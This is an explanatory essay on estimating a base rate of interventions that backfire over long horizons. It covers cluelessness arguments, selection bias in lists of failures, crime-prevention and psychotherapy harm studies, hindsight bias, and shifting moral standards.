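# How often interventions turn out to do the opposite of what was intended: estimating a base rate over long horizons

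## What a sign-error rate would measure

A sign error occurs when an intervention that people expected to help does net harm, or one they expected to harm does net good. The term comes from evaluation, where benefits are counted as positive and harms as negative. Drugs, school programs, foreign aid and laws all supply examples. A sign-error rate would measure the share of interventions whose net effect, judged over decades rather than months, is the opposite of what their designers expected. This share is a base rate, the frequency of a property in a defined class of cases. People who plan for the distant future would like to know it, and anyone could use it as a starting estimate for a new case about which they knew little else.

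The definition leaves open whose expectations count, what the harm is compared with, and when the outcome is judged. Each of these choices can change the rate substantially.

### Effects and counterfactuals

Here, an intervention is any deliberate action, program or policy meant to improve an outcome. Its effect is what happened minus what would have happened without it, which evaluators call the counterfactual. If unemployment falls after a job program opens, the program may still have done harm, because unemployment might have fallen further without it.

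Nobody can observe what would have happened without an intervention, so evaluators need a substitute. In a randomized trial, the people who don't receive the treatment show roughly what would have happened to those who do. This works well for averages over many people, but not for a war, a treaty or the founding of a company, because each happens only once. There may also be a deeper problem. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, usually hold that one action is better than another if and only if its consequences are better. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, objects that this formula makes no sense on one understanding and carries a startling metaphysical presupposition about counterfactuals on another. The objection doesn't matter for a vaccine trial. It is hard to dismiss when asking whether some alliance of 1900 had done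 net good by 2000, because there may be no definite fact about how the century would have gone otherwise.

Evaluators often put effects on a common scale by dividing the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated groups by the outcome's standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals differ. If test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and pupils in a program score 3 points higher on average than pupils outside it, the effect size is +0.2 SD. By convention, a positive sign means a better outcome, so a drug that cuts deaths has a positive effect.

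### Three comparisons under one word

Strictly, a reversal occurs when a later and better-supported verdict has the opposite sign to the earlier one. Writers use the word more loosely and conflate at least three comparisons that can give quite different rates.

One sets the expected effect against the measured effect. A ministry forecasts that a program will raise test scores, and a trial finds that it lowered them. To count such cases a researcher needs a record of what people expected before the results came in, and often no such record exists. (That somebody paid for the program is some evidence that they expected it to work, but only some.)

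Another comparison is between the short-run and long-run effects of the same intervention on the same measure. The sign can flip without anybody having been wrong. For example, a surgeon who recommends a hard operation expects it to harm the patient for a month and help for years.

The last compares a past verdict with a present one, and the two can differ even if the effect has not changed. Better data on the same five years can overturn a verdict. So can a change in values, as when a later generation counts harm to people whom an earlier generation left out.

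Someone who has to decide today wants to know how often the sign expected at the outset differs from the sign of the long-run effect. Very few data sets measure this directly. Most contain forecasts and short-run results, or one study and its successor, so inferring that rate from them requires an argument.

A perfect count of overturned verdicts would still not equal the rate at which the original verdicts were wrong, because later verdicts can be wrong too. Suppose early verdicts have the wrong sign 20 percent of the time and later ones 10 percent, independently of each other. The two will disagree in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26 percent of cases, which overstates the early error rate. If both verdicts are wrong because of the same hidden harm, they agree, and the count is too low.

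### The horizon and the running total

The horizon is the time between an intervention and the point at which somebody judges its effects. The choice of horizon can change whether an intervention counts as good or harmful. A hypothetical program that does 2 units of good a year for 5 years, and then 1 unit of harm a year for 20 years, has done 10 units of net good after 5 years and 10 units of net harm after 25.

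| Year of judgment | Effect in that year | Total since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +2 | +10 |
| 10 | −1 | +5 |
| 15 | −1 | 0 |
| 25 | −1 | −10 |

An evaluator in year 5 finds a success, and one in year 25 finds a failure of the same size. Between years 5 and 15 the yearly effect is negative but the total is still positive, so in year 10 two competent evaluators with identical data can disagree about the sign if one measures the yearly effect and the other the total. A data set that mixes yearly effects with totals will therefore contain apparent reversals that come only from the difference in measure.

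The sign also depends on the choice of discount rate, because economists commonly give less weight to benefits that come later. At 3 percent a year, the whole 25-year run is worth about −3.7 units, and at 7 percent, about +0.6.

*On the proportional hazards assumption in Cox regression* (Dickman, 2024) describes a real case of this, reproducing an analysis of two operations for stomach cancer, D1-dissection and the more extensive D2-dissection. More of the D2 patients died soon after surgery, but the survival curves, which plot the share of patients still alive, cross after 53 months, and beyond that point the D2 group is ahead. A standard method that summarizes the whole follow-up as one ratio of death rates gave 0.97, where 1 means no difference, and the gap was well within what chance would produce. That single ratio doesn't show that the more extensive operation looks worse at two years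 and better at eight.

Looking at one period at a time can also make an effect seem to reverse when it hasn't. Two hypothetical groups of 100 patients each include 20 who are frail. A treatment kills 10 of the frail patients in its group in the first year and has no effect after that. Nobody else dies that year. In the second year, half of the remaining frail patients in each group die, and everyone else survives. The treated group loses 5 of its 90 survivors and the untreated group loses 10 of its 100, so a second-year comparison makes the treatment look protective. Over both years, 15 treated patients die, compared with 10 untreated patients. The treated group does better in the second year only because the treatment had already killed many of the people most likely to die.

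### What goes above and below the line

A sign-error rate needs a numerator, a denominator, and a rule for unsettled cases. The numerator should count only programs that made their target worse. A program with no effect doesn't count, even though it wastes money that might have done good elsewhere. If 100 programs were all expected to help, and 20 help, 70 make no difference and 10 do harm, then 80 failed but the sign-error rate is 10 percent. Evidence that most programs fail therefore does not show that most backfire.

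A study almost never returns an estimate of exactly zero. Of the 70 programs that truly do nothing, about half will show a small negative estimate by chance. The same sampling noise gives some real effects the wrong sign, though less often. A researcher who counted every estimate below zero would record about 35 false harms alongside the 10 real ones. So the numerator needs a threshold, such as a harm large enough to matter and too large for chance to explain easily, and the rate will depend on that threshold.

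The denominator is harder to establish because it should contain every intervention of the kind in question, including those that worked as planned and that nobody wrote about. It should also contain interventions that people expected to do harm, since the full definition of a sign error includes expecting harm from something that would help. But planners seldom launch such interventions, and a policy that a government wrongly rejected as dangerous never produces an outcome to evaluate. A rate taken from launched programs therefore covers only half of the definition.

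The sign-error rate also depends on how the researcher counts unresolved cases. Suppose evaluators find that 10 of 100 interventions did harm and 50 did good or nothing, while 40 remain in dispute. The rate is 10 percent if the disputed cases all count as free of error, about 17 percent (10 out of 60) if the researcher drops them, and 50 percent if they all count as errors. Dropping them is the usual practice, but it assumes that the disputed cases resemble the settled ones. That is doubtful over long horizons, since the consequences that take longest to arrive are also the hardest to trace.

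### Why people want the number

Much of the interest in a sign-error rate comes from a problem that philosophers call cluelessness, which James Lenman raised in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* summarizes his argument. Actions that affect which people are born have massive later effects that we cannot work out. Many of the most important actions do this, and many trivial ones help bring such actions about. The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny fraction of the actual ones. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, it is nearly impossible to know whether anybody has ever acted rightly, even Hitler in starting the Holocaust. Lenman concluded that consequentialism is false, because Hitler clearly acted wrongly.

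The moral theory matters less here than the claim about the ocean. One reply in the same notes is that, in ordinary speech, people treat a chain of causes as broken once another person's free choice or a coincidence intervenes. An evaluator who adopted that rule would have a natural place to stop counting effects. But according to the notes, the rule may stray too far from what consequentialists care about, because the reasons for giving to famine relief do not seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused the famine.

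Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts the claim about actual consequences and comes close to quantifying it. *Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) takes the case of helping an old lady across the road. The delay shifts other people's journeys by seconds. Some of those people were going to conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' difference is enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child goes on to do then counts among the effects of helping. Greaves considers two reasons to think the foreseeable effect will still determine the sign of the total. The unforeseen effects might fade, but the number of altered lives grows with each generation. Or the good and bad surprises might cancel out, but the sum of n independent steps, each equally likely to go up or down, typically lies at a distance from zero that grows with the square root of n.

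Suppose an action has a foreseeable benefit of 10 units, followed by later effects that are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 unit each. After 100 such effects, the chance that the total is negative is about 16 percent. After 10,000 it is about 46 percent, and after a million it is 49.6 percent. Under these assumptions, the rate approaches one half but never exceeds it. Greaves also argues that the foreseeable effects give the right sign in only roughly half of cases.

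No data went into that result, so it is not a base rate, and it is less damaging than it sounds. In the example, the expected value of the action, the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, stays at +10. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it gives no reason to act differently. The forum essay *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply to Lenman's paper of the same title, likewise holds that high but invisible stakes do not undermine ordinary expected-value judgments.

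In complex cluelessness, there are real reasons to expect the unforeseen effects to be systematically good, others to expect them to be systematically bad, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is the distribution of bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the children's deaths that the nets avert, but saving those children also changes the size of the population for decades. The arguments about whether that is good or bad do not mirror each other as the stories about the old lady do, so we can't assume they cancel out. A discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between the two kinds of cluelessness fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

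When it is unclear how to weigh an intervention's effects, the record of past weighings may be evidence. In philosophy of science, the pessimistic induction is the inference that present theories are probably false because so many earlier ones were. Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also called *Cluelessness*, applies the same reasoning to attempts to do good. DiGiovanni argues that our grasp of the total consequences of any two actions is too coarse to justify preferring either one on impartial grounds. Part of the support comes from effective altruists, who try to find the most beneficial use of their money or careers. On DiGiovanni's account, they have repeatedly discovered considerations that flipped the sign of an intervention (early warnings about AI risk are one contested instance). There are probably more such discoveries to come.

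DiGiovanni grants that disagreement about this step comes partly from differing intuitions about how to extrapolate from the history of discovered backfire risks. A base rate would replace some of those intuitions with counts. It is less clear how many, because the effects evaluators have measured run for years or decades, while DiGiovanni's argument concerns consequences over an unlimited horizon. The induction also relies on present verdicts to show that past ones were mistaken, so the more it discredits present verdicts, the weaker its own evidence becomes. And even a long list of remembered mistakes doesn't give a rate without the total number of interventions it was drawn from.

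## Lists of interventions that backfired

People who argue that good intentions often go wrong usually start from a list of cases in which they did. Such a list usually omits the total number of interventions tried, and which cases it includes depends on what came to people's attention as well as on how often interventions backfired.

### From the true rate to the recorded one

Take a class of N interventions and let r be the share that are reversals. Suppose that a reversal has a chance a of getting into some record, which could be a book, a journal or simply people's memory, and that any other case has a chance c. The record will then hold about N × r × a reversals and about N × (1 − r) × c other cases. N cancels, and the share of reversals in the record is

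ra / (ra + (1 − r)c).

Suppose that 5 percent of interventions are reversals, and that the record includes 60 percent of reversals and 3 percent of other interventions. Out of 1,000 interventions, 50 are reversals, and the record includes 30 of them, along with about 28.5 of the other 950. Reversals therefore make up 51 percent of the record, and a reader who took that share as the rate for all interventions would estimate about ten times the true rate.

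The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the number of reversals per non-reversal. The recorded odds equal the true odds multiplied by a/c. A historian who misses most cases of both kinds still gets the right rate if she misses the same proportion of each. If she doesn't, the recorded share of 51 percent is compatible with almost any true rate.

| How many times likelier a reversal is to enter the record (a/c) | True rate behind a recorded share of 51% |
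|---|---|
| 0.2 | 84% |
| 1 | 51% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 100 | 1% |

A list that contains only failures is the extreme case. Its compiler deliberately omits everything else, so c is zero and the recorded share is 100 percent whatever r is. Lists of medical practices that later trials overturned have the same defect unless the compiler also counts the practices that survived testing.

### Famous failures and unpublished ones

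In popular writing, a is probably much larger than c. A program that turned children into criminals makes a better story than one that changed nothing, and people repeat it for decades.

Researchers can have the opposite bias. In *Cures That Harm*, the criminologist Joan McCord (2003) described five types of crime prevention program that harmed some participants despite a promising rationale, design and execution. One was the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which she had followed up herself. Nobody had published the results for two others, which used court volunteers and healthful group activities, although their research designs were appealing. McCord took this as a sign of a strong bias against reporting that well-meaning programs do harm. She wrote that even when independent evaluators try to publish such a finding, editors may reject it because they see no constructive value in it.

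Some harms are never detected, so no one has the chance to suppress them. Evaluators will miss harms if they rely on clients' appreciation. They will also miss them if they measure too few outcomes, because a program can reduce crime while increasing mental illness and alcohol abuse. McCord also pointed out that no public database would let anyone check whether a type of program meets even minimum requirements for doing good and avoiding harm.

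Suppose evaluators publish 10 percent of reversals and 30 percent of other results. If the true reversal rate is 5 percent, reversals will make up about 1.7 percent of published results. The same 5 percent could therefore look like one half in a popular history and almost nothing in the published literature, and a reader who doesn't know how cases entered each record can't tell whether to adjust the rate up or down.

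McCord's five types of program are good evidence that careful people can do harm with a reasonable plan. But she chose them because they did harm, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### A count with a denominator

Welsh and Rocque (2014), in *When crime prevention harms*, looked for harmful effects in studies that other researchers had collected for a different purpose. The studies came from reviews by the Campbell Collaboration, a network whose reviewers search for every study of a type of program that meets set standards, including unpublished ones. Of its 34 reviews on crime and justice, Welsh and Rocque used the 15 that covered programs aimed at individuals, included offending as an outcome, and compared participants with a control group. These reviews contained 574 studies and 645 independent effect sizes.

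Welsh and Rocque counted an effect as harmful if the treated group did significantly worse than the control group on a measure of offending. "Significantly" usually means that chance would produce a gap that large less than 5 percent of the time if the program had no effect. They found 22 harmful effects, or 3.4 percent, each from a different study.

| Type of program | Studies | Effects | Significantly better | No significant difference | Significantly worse |
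|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scared Straight | 7 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Boot camps | 32 | 43 | 4 | 34 | 5 |
| Drug courts | 154 | 154 | 71 | 78 | 5 |
| Anti-bullying | 53 | 82 | 34 | 47 | 1 |
| Mentoring | 20 | 20 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| All 15 types | 574 | 645 | 232 | 391 | 22 |

They counted by study instead of by effect and estimated a base rate of 3.8 percent, about 1 in 26. Unlike McCord's five, this is a real rate, because its denominator includes the successes and the non-events. It probably understates how many programs do harm, though, because many real harms are too small for a single study to detect.

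Suppose a program raises the share of participants who reoffend from 50 to 55 percent. A study with 100 people in each group has only about an 11 percent chance of finding a significant harm. With 1,000 people in each group, the chance is about 61 percent. If one program in ten did this much harm and every study had 100 people per group, roughly 65 of the 645 effects would come from harmful programs, and evaluators would flag about 7 of them. They would record the rest as "no significant difference", along with programs that had no effect.

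But chance also raises the count. A program with no effect has a 2.5 percent chance of looking significantly harmful. If the 391 null results came from such programs, about 10 others would have looked harmful by chance, nearly half of the 22. So some of the 22 harms are probably not real, while an unknown number of real harms are among the 391. If small harms are common, the missed harms probably outnumber the false ones, but we can't tell from the counts alone whether they are common.

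Welsh and Rocque warn against treating a single negative effect as evidence that a program does harm. The effect may be due to sampling error, especially when only a few of many studies of a program found negative effects. Ten of the 22 studies also reported positive or null effects on other outcomes, so the net effect could be positive or negative. In some studies of juvenile boot camps, the control group received drug counseling and basic education while the boot camp group spent more time on physical exercise. The boot camp group could do worse than that control group without doing worse than it would have with no program.

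Counting statistically significant results is a crude way to identify harmful programs, as the two programs where harm looks most and least believable show. Scared Straight programs take teenagers into prisons, where inmates try to frighten them away from crime. Only two of the seven studies found a significant harm, but the difference favored the control group in the other five too. If the program had no effect, the chance that all seven studies would lean toward harm would be 1 in 128. The Campbell reviewers pooled the studies and found the program harmful overall. Drug courts, which supervise offenders through treatment, had significant harms in 5 of 154 results, but on average they reduced reoffending by 12 percent. Welsh and Rocque think those five courts very likely carried out a sound idea badly, though they acknowledge that the original studies give too few details to be sure.

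Fifteen of the 22 harmful results came from dissertations and unpublished government reports. A search of only the published literature would have found the other 7, a recording chance of about one third. That fits McCord's suspicion, but it doesn't show how large the bias is. Estimating its size also requires the share of the other 552 studies that were unpublished, because the bias depends on the ratio of the two groups' recording chances.

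A list of harmful programs that leaves out the successful ones is also a poor basis for explaining the harm. McCord thought the most likely cause was peer influence, in which young offenders treated together encourage one another to misbehave. Of the 19 harmful programs that Welsh and Rocque could classify, 14 worked with groups, but this is weak evidence for her explanation. A high percentage of effective programs for young people also work with groups, and 10 of the 14 harmful group programs were for adults, to whom nobody had applied the theory. Group treatment may still be risky, but to find out, a researcher would have to compare how often group and individual programs cause harm.

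The 3.4 percent also describes a short horizon, since follow-ups of 6 or 12 months are the norm in this field. Where reviewers reported several follow-ups, Welsh and Rocque took the latest, which removed at least one apparent harm. Three years after a program for disruptive boys in Montréal, mothers rated the treated boys as more delinquent than the untreated ones, though teachers and the boys did not. Much longer follow-ups showed no harm, so the program isn't among the 22. The two best-known harmful programs in the field, the Cambridge-Somerville study and the Adolescent Transitions Program, are also missing, because none of the 15 reviews covered them. Welsh and Rocque thought it imprudent to add them afterwards, and they were right, since choosing cases for their fame would have reintroduced the bias that the reviews had kept out.

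### Lilienfeld's list and its retest

Psychotherapy has its own list, and other researchers later checked each entry. For *Psychological Treatments That Cause Harm* (2007), Scott Lilienfeld searched a database of psychology research by pairing words such as "therapy" with words such as "harm", "worse" and "iatrogenic" (caused by the treatment). He also went through earlier reviews of patients who deteriorated. A treatment qualified if it had been shown to harm clients or others, such as relatives, if the harm lasted, and if independent teams had replicated the finding. Twelve treatments qualified, and Lilienfeld called ten of them probably harmful to some people and two possibly harmful. He described the list as provisional.

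Lilienfeld's list can't give a rate of harm, because the correct denominator is the number of treatments with enough research behind them to reveal a lasting harm, and nobody knows that number. Dividing the 12 treatments on the list by the total number of psychotherapies, which Lilienfeld puts at well over 500, would give about 2 percent. But most of the 500 had never gone through a controlled trial, so nobody could have found them harmful by his standards. Lilienfeld says that a treatment's absence from the list doesn't imply that it is safe.

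His definition of harm also differs from a sign error because it covers treatments that harm some clients even if they help on average. Grief counseling for ordinary bereavement is on the list because of a worry that many clients would have done better without it, although a meta-analysis pooling 23 randomized trials found an average benefit of 0.13 SD. His definition does compare clients with how they would have fared without treatment, so it counts treatments that merely slow recovery. One example is critical incident stress debriefing, a group session soon after a traumatic event in which a leader encourages people to talk through their emotions. Most participants improve afterwards and say it helped, but in two randomized trials, people who had received it were worse off on several measures at 13 months and at 3 years than people who had only been assessed.

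Lilienfeld considered two general rates and trusted neither. The first was the estimate that 3 to 10 percent of clients get worse after psychotherapy, which counts clients rather than harmful treatments. It includes clients who would have got worse anyway and leaves out those who improved less than they would have without treatment. The second was the share of studies with a negative effect size, which meta-analysts had reported as 9 percent in a collection of 475 psychotherapy studies and as high as 29 percent in a review of treatments for adolescent behavior problems. Lilienfeld points out that chance could produce many of these negative results. If every treatment had a true benefit of 0.1 SD and every study compared two groups of 50 people, about 31 percent of the estimates would still be negative.

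Williams, Botanov and colleagues (2021), in *Potentially harmful therapies*, re-examined the studies behind the list, which included more than 70 randomized trials and more than 500 statistical tests. For each treatment, they checked whether researchers had reported the statistics correctly, whether the studies were large enough to detect a plausible effect, and whether they had found significant results more often than studies of that size should. They then compared the evidence for harm with the evidence for no effect and for benefit.

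Harm looked consistent for two of the twelve entries, debriefing and Scared Straight, and it could be substantial if one selected the effects pessimistically. Harm from grief counseling and from DARE, a program in which police officers teach schoolchildren to refuse drugs, appeared unlikely. According to the University of Kansas's *Study weighs evidence of psychological treatments deemed 'harmful'* (2021), grief counseling may even help, while DARE lacks evidence of any benefit. For most of the others, including boot camps, the data were too few or the results ambiguous.

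The share of entries that survived is 2 of 12, or 17 percent, if every unresolved case counts as a mistake, and 2 of 4 if unresolved cases are dropped. Neither figure is a good estimate of Lilienfeld's accuracy, because the main evidence for four of his entries was case reports of rare and striking events, not trials. In rebirthing sessions, for example, therapists wrapped children in blankets and squeezed them to imitate birth, and several children suffocated. Those deaths show that the treatment can kill, but a review limited to randomized trials could neither confirm nor rule out the harm.

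Scientific American's *Some Psychological Interventions Are More Harmful Than Helpful* also reports limits in the existing evidence. Statistical typos were very rare, but fewer than 20 percent of the results came with enough information to check. Most of the trials compared the treatment with no treatment, which the team calls the weakest possible comparison and one that could make a treatment look better than it is.

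The retest matters for the pessimistic induction because findings of harm can be overturned too. Anyone who cited DARE in 2007 as a program that increased drug use would have had to say by 2021 that it had no effect. Under a strict definition this is not a reversal, because the later finding was no effect, but it does remove DARE from the count of sign errors.

### Failed nudges and the cobra story

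*Learning from Behavioural Changes That Fail* (Magda Osman, Scott McLachlan and colleagues, 2020) collects attempts to change people's behavior that did not produce the intended result, and sorts them by the causal pathway that led to the failure. The collection suits its purpose, which is to help designers anticipate what might go wrong. It isn't suited to estimating a sign-error rate, because it includes interventions that had no effect, or that worked but had unwanted side effects, alongside those that backfired.

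The cobra effect, the most famous entry on popular lists, may also be the worst documented. In the usual version, British officials in colonial Delhi offered a bounty for dead cobras, and residents began breeding cobras to collect it. When the officials found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their snakes, which left the city with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert named the effect in a 2001 book. Retellings seldom include a date, an official's name or a document from the time. Even if there was a bounty and people did breed snakes for it, the policy backfired only if Delhi ended up with more cobras than it would have had without the bounty, and no known count would settle this.

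The 1902 rat bounty in Hanoi, then under French rule, is better documented, and the historian Michael Vann has studied the records. The administration paid for each rat's tail, and officials noticed live rats without tails and learned that people were raising rats for the money. This establishes that people exploited the bounty, but not that it left Hanoi with more rats.

The selection formula assumes that every recorded reversal happened. But a good story can enter the record even if it is false or missing the decisive detail. Such stories raise the recorded share of reversals further, as do cases whose harm later studies fail to confirm.

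### What two overlapping lists can estimate

If at least two people have compiled lists of failures separately, we can estimate the total number of failures from how much the lists overlap. Biologists count the fish in a lake the same way. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many fish in a second catch have marks. If a fifth do, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

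Suppose that list A contains 60 reversals, list B contains 40, and 12 appear on both. List A includes 12 of the 40 reversals on list B, or 30 percent, so it presumably includes about 30 percent of all reversals. The total is then about 60 / 0.3 = 200, of which 112 are on neither list. In general, the estimate is the product of the two lists' lengths divided by the number of reversals on both.

Estimating the total from the overlap between two lists works only if being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Compilers read each other and prefer the same famous cases, so the overlap will usually be too large. An overlap of 24 instead of 12 would lower the estimate to 100. The estimate also leaves out cases that nobody could have found, such as harms that no evaluator measured.

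Real lists don't meet the conditions well. Lilienfeld lists 12 types of treatment, and Welsh and Rocque found harmful effects in 8 types of program. Scared Straight and boot camps are on both lists, which gives an estimate of 12 × 8 / 2 = 48 harmful types, but that number means very little. Most of Lilienfeld's entries, such as therapies that recover supposedly lost memories, could not appear in a review of crime programs, which makes the estimate too high. Both lists rely on the same reviewers' work on Scared Straight, which makes it too low. Welsh and Rocque also count a type of program as harmful if even one study found a harmful effect, so their list includes drug courts, although these work on average.

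Even a perfect estimate of 200 reversals would not give a rate. The rate would be 20 percent if people had tried 1,000 interventions and 2 percent if they had tried 10,000, with the same two lists and the same overlap. A researcher can estimate a, the chance that a reversal gets onto a list, from the overlap, but not c or r. To find r, she would also need to know how many interventions did not reverse. She could estimate that from two independent lists of uneventful interventions, but hardly anyone compiles even one.

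## Cases whose verdict depends on changing standards or an unknown counterfactual

Almost everyone agrees on the goals of the crime and therapy programs on those lists, and most of their evaluators had control groups. Wars, school systems and religious missions lack both agreed goals and control groups, but they are the cases that people can look back on over a century or more, and verdicts on many of them have reversed. Before counting such a reversal as a sign error, a researcher has to work out whether anyone was wrong about the consequences, and whether anyone knows them even now.

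### New facts and new standards

A verdict on an intervention depends on beliefs about its effects and on a standard for whose interests count and how much. Either can change without the other. To tell which has changed, a researcher can judge the result by the original standard, using what is now known about its effects, and ask whether the people responsible would have called it a failure themselves.

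In the 1950s the pediatrician Benjamin Spock, whose manual was the best-known guide for American parents, recommended putting babies to sleep on their stomachs, partly because a baby who vomited while lying on its back might choke. Researchers later compared babies who had died suddenly in their sleep with babies who had not, and found that sleeping on the stomach raised the risk. Ruth Gilbert and colleagues estimated in 2005 that a proper review of the evidence in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the United Kingdom alone. The verdict on Spock's advice doesn't depend on changing standards, because he wanted babies to live, as do the doctors who now recommend the opposite.

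American boarding schools for Native American children are close to the opposite case. Richard Henry Pratt, an army officer, founded the Carlisle school in Pennsylvania in 1879. The school brought in children from distant reservations, cut their hair and forbade them to speak their own languages. In 1892 Pratt summed up his purpose as "Kill the Indian in him, and save the man." Native languages did decline, and in 2024 President Joe Biden formally apologized for the schools. Pratt had predicted this consequence correctly. He counted it as a benefit, and most people now count it as a harm. (The children who died at the schools are a separate matter, since he didn't want that.)

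In other cases, both factual beliefs and moral standards changed. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize Carrie Buck. Officials called Buck, her mother and her baby daughter feeble-minded, and they expected sterilization to prevent the birth of more people who would depend on the state. They were wrong about the facts, and the daughter made her school's honor roll before she died at eight. But most people today would also say that a state may not sterilize a woman against her will even if its predictions about her children are right. Virginia's governor apologized in 2002.

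When both the evidence and the standards have changed, it can be impossible to say which change caused the reversal. Suppose a program's founders believed it gave participants 10 units of benefit and did 4 units of harm to outsiders, whom they did not count. Later research puts the benefit at 6 and the harm at 8, and later judges count everybody equally. Either change alone would leave a net benefit of 6, but together they produce a net harm of 2.

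| | Founders' facts | Later facts |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' standard (participants only) | +10 | +6 |
| Later standard (everybody) | +6 | −2 |

The verdict is negative only if both the facts and the standard change. The founders overestimated the benefit, but the program still did good by their own standard.

### Remembering what people expected

Where people left no written prediction, somebody has to reconstruct what they expected and wanted, and that person already knows how things turned out.

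Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's estimates of how likely it was, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a 150-word description of an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence presenting one of the outcomes as the true one, which was false for three of the four groups. Students who read no outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 percent, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. Six runs of the experiment, using four different events, produced 24 such comparisons. In all 24, students who had read that an outcome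 happened rated it more probable than students who had read no outcome, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

Fischhoff asked other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average, which was not significantly better. When he asked a further group to guess the answers of students who didn't know the outcome, the gap was 8.7 points. Knowing the outcome also affected which facts students considered relevant. The description mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read of a British victory rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 for students who had read no outcome. A historian who knows that a policy ended badly may similarly find clear warnings in documents that seemed unremarkable to the officials who received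 them.

Later replications of this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page from a public record of replications, lists a successful one by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 SD. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12 SD across all their comparisons. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but its abstract is worded so much like Seda and colleagues' that it probably describes the same data. The bias is probably real, but its size in any new setting is uncertain.

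Hindsight bias can remove cases from a count of sign errors. In Fischhoff's first experiment, reading that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds that readers gave it. Suppose a program did net harm, and its designers had put the chance of that at 40 percent, or odds of 2 to 3. A later researcher whose reconstruction doubles those odds will put the designers' estimate at 4 to 3, or 57 percent. She will conclude that they expected harm and leave the case out, although they expected the program to help. If they had put the chance at 20 percent, the same doubling would give only 33 percent, and she would classify the case correctly. The bias therefore matters most where the designers were in doubt, and it also makes them look more reckless than they were.

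### Should a change of standard count?

If the aim is to test how well people predict consequences, a case should not count as a reversal only because standards changed. Pratt's forecast about languages came true, and counting his case would classify him as a bad forecaster because later generations disagreed with his values. Under that method, even people who predicted every consequence perfectly would have a positive error rate.

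The argument for counting Pratt's boarding schools is that people trying to do good can fail by misjudging what is good as well as by misjudging what will happen. If later standards are better informed, for example because people have listened to the schools' former pupils, then Pratt made a mistake that someone deciding today could make too. A long record of such mistakes would be evidence that present standards also fail to consider some people.

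The disagreement depends on whether standards improve over time or only change. If they only change, today's standards are no more valid than those of 1892, and Pratt would have condemned much of what his critics approve. A count of reversals would then measure only how fast values change.

Experiments suggest that people can widen a category without learning anything new. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of blue dots dropped from half to 6 percent, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Scientific American reported a similar result with computer-generated faces that independent raters had already placed on a scale from harmless to threatening. When threatening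 faces became rare, people started to see threats in fairly innocuous ones. People who reviewed the ethics of mock research proposals likewise began to reject harmless ones once unethical ones became scarce. With the dots, the effect persisted when the researchers warned participants about it, and when they told and paid them to resist it.

If judges of social programs behave this way, the recorded rate of harm can stay level or rise while programs get safer. Suppose 10 of every 100 early programs do grave harm and another 10 do mild harm, and judges count only the grave cases, so the recorded rate is 10 percent. A generation later, 2 in 100 do grave harm and 10 do mild harm, but judges now count both, so the recorded rate is 12 percent.

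It would be a mistake to explain away the apology for the boarding schools like this, because the participants judged dots and faces in a laboratory, whereas attitudes to the schools changed over a century in which former pupils described what had happened to them. The experiments do undermine the assumption that a stricter standard must be better informed. The cautious course is to report two rates, one using the original standard and one using the present standard, and to say which reversals appear only in the second.

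### The medieval longtermists

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the view that far-future effects should dominate many of today's most important decisions. They consider an objection based on people in the Middle Ages who might have held the same view. Such people would probably have had no idea of the benefits of science, so they would not have tried to bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions sooner. They might instead have backed efforts to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. If people today are in a similar position, their estimates of far-future effects may be just as far off.

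The example combines two failures. Overlooking science is a missed opportunity, which isn't a sign error because nobody expected harm from something that helped. Backing violent conversion could be a sign error. Its supporters believed that baptism saved souls, which is a claim about consequences, and they gave little weight to the choice of the person baptized, which is a matter of standards. Today's standard was at least partly available to them. In 796 Alcuin, an adviser to Charlemagne, objected to the forced baptism of the Saxons because he thought force could not make anybody believe.

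Greaves and MacAskill give three answers to the objection. First, failing to think of a relevant possibility is like lacking any other piece of information, so it can make a decision turn out badly without making it irrational at the time. Second, a decision-maker can include a catch-all category for everything she has not thought of. Third, the existence of better options that nobody has thought of does not discredit her assessment of the options she has. These answers concern whether it is rational to act on present estimates, and a base rate could still inform those estimates. Greaves and MacAskill accept that unknown considerations can affect which probabilities are reasonable, and a measured rate of past sign errors would be one way to decide by how much.

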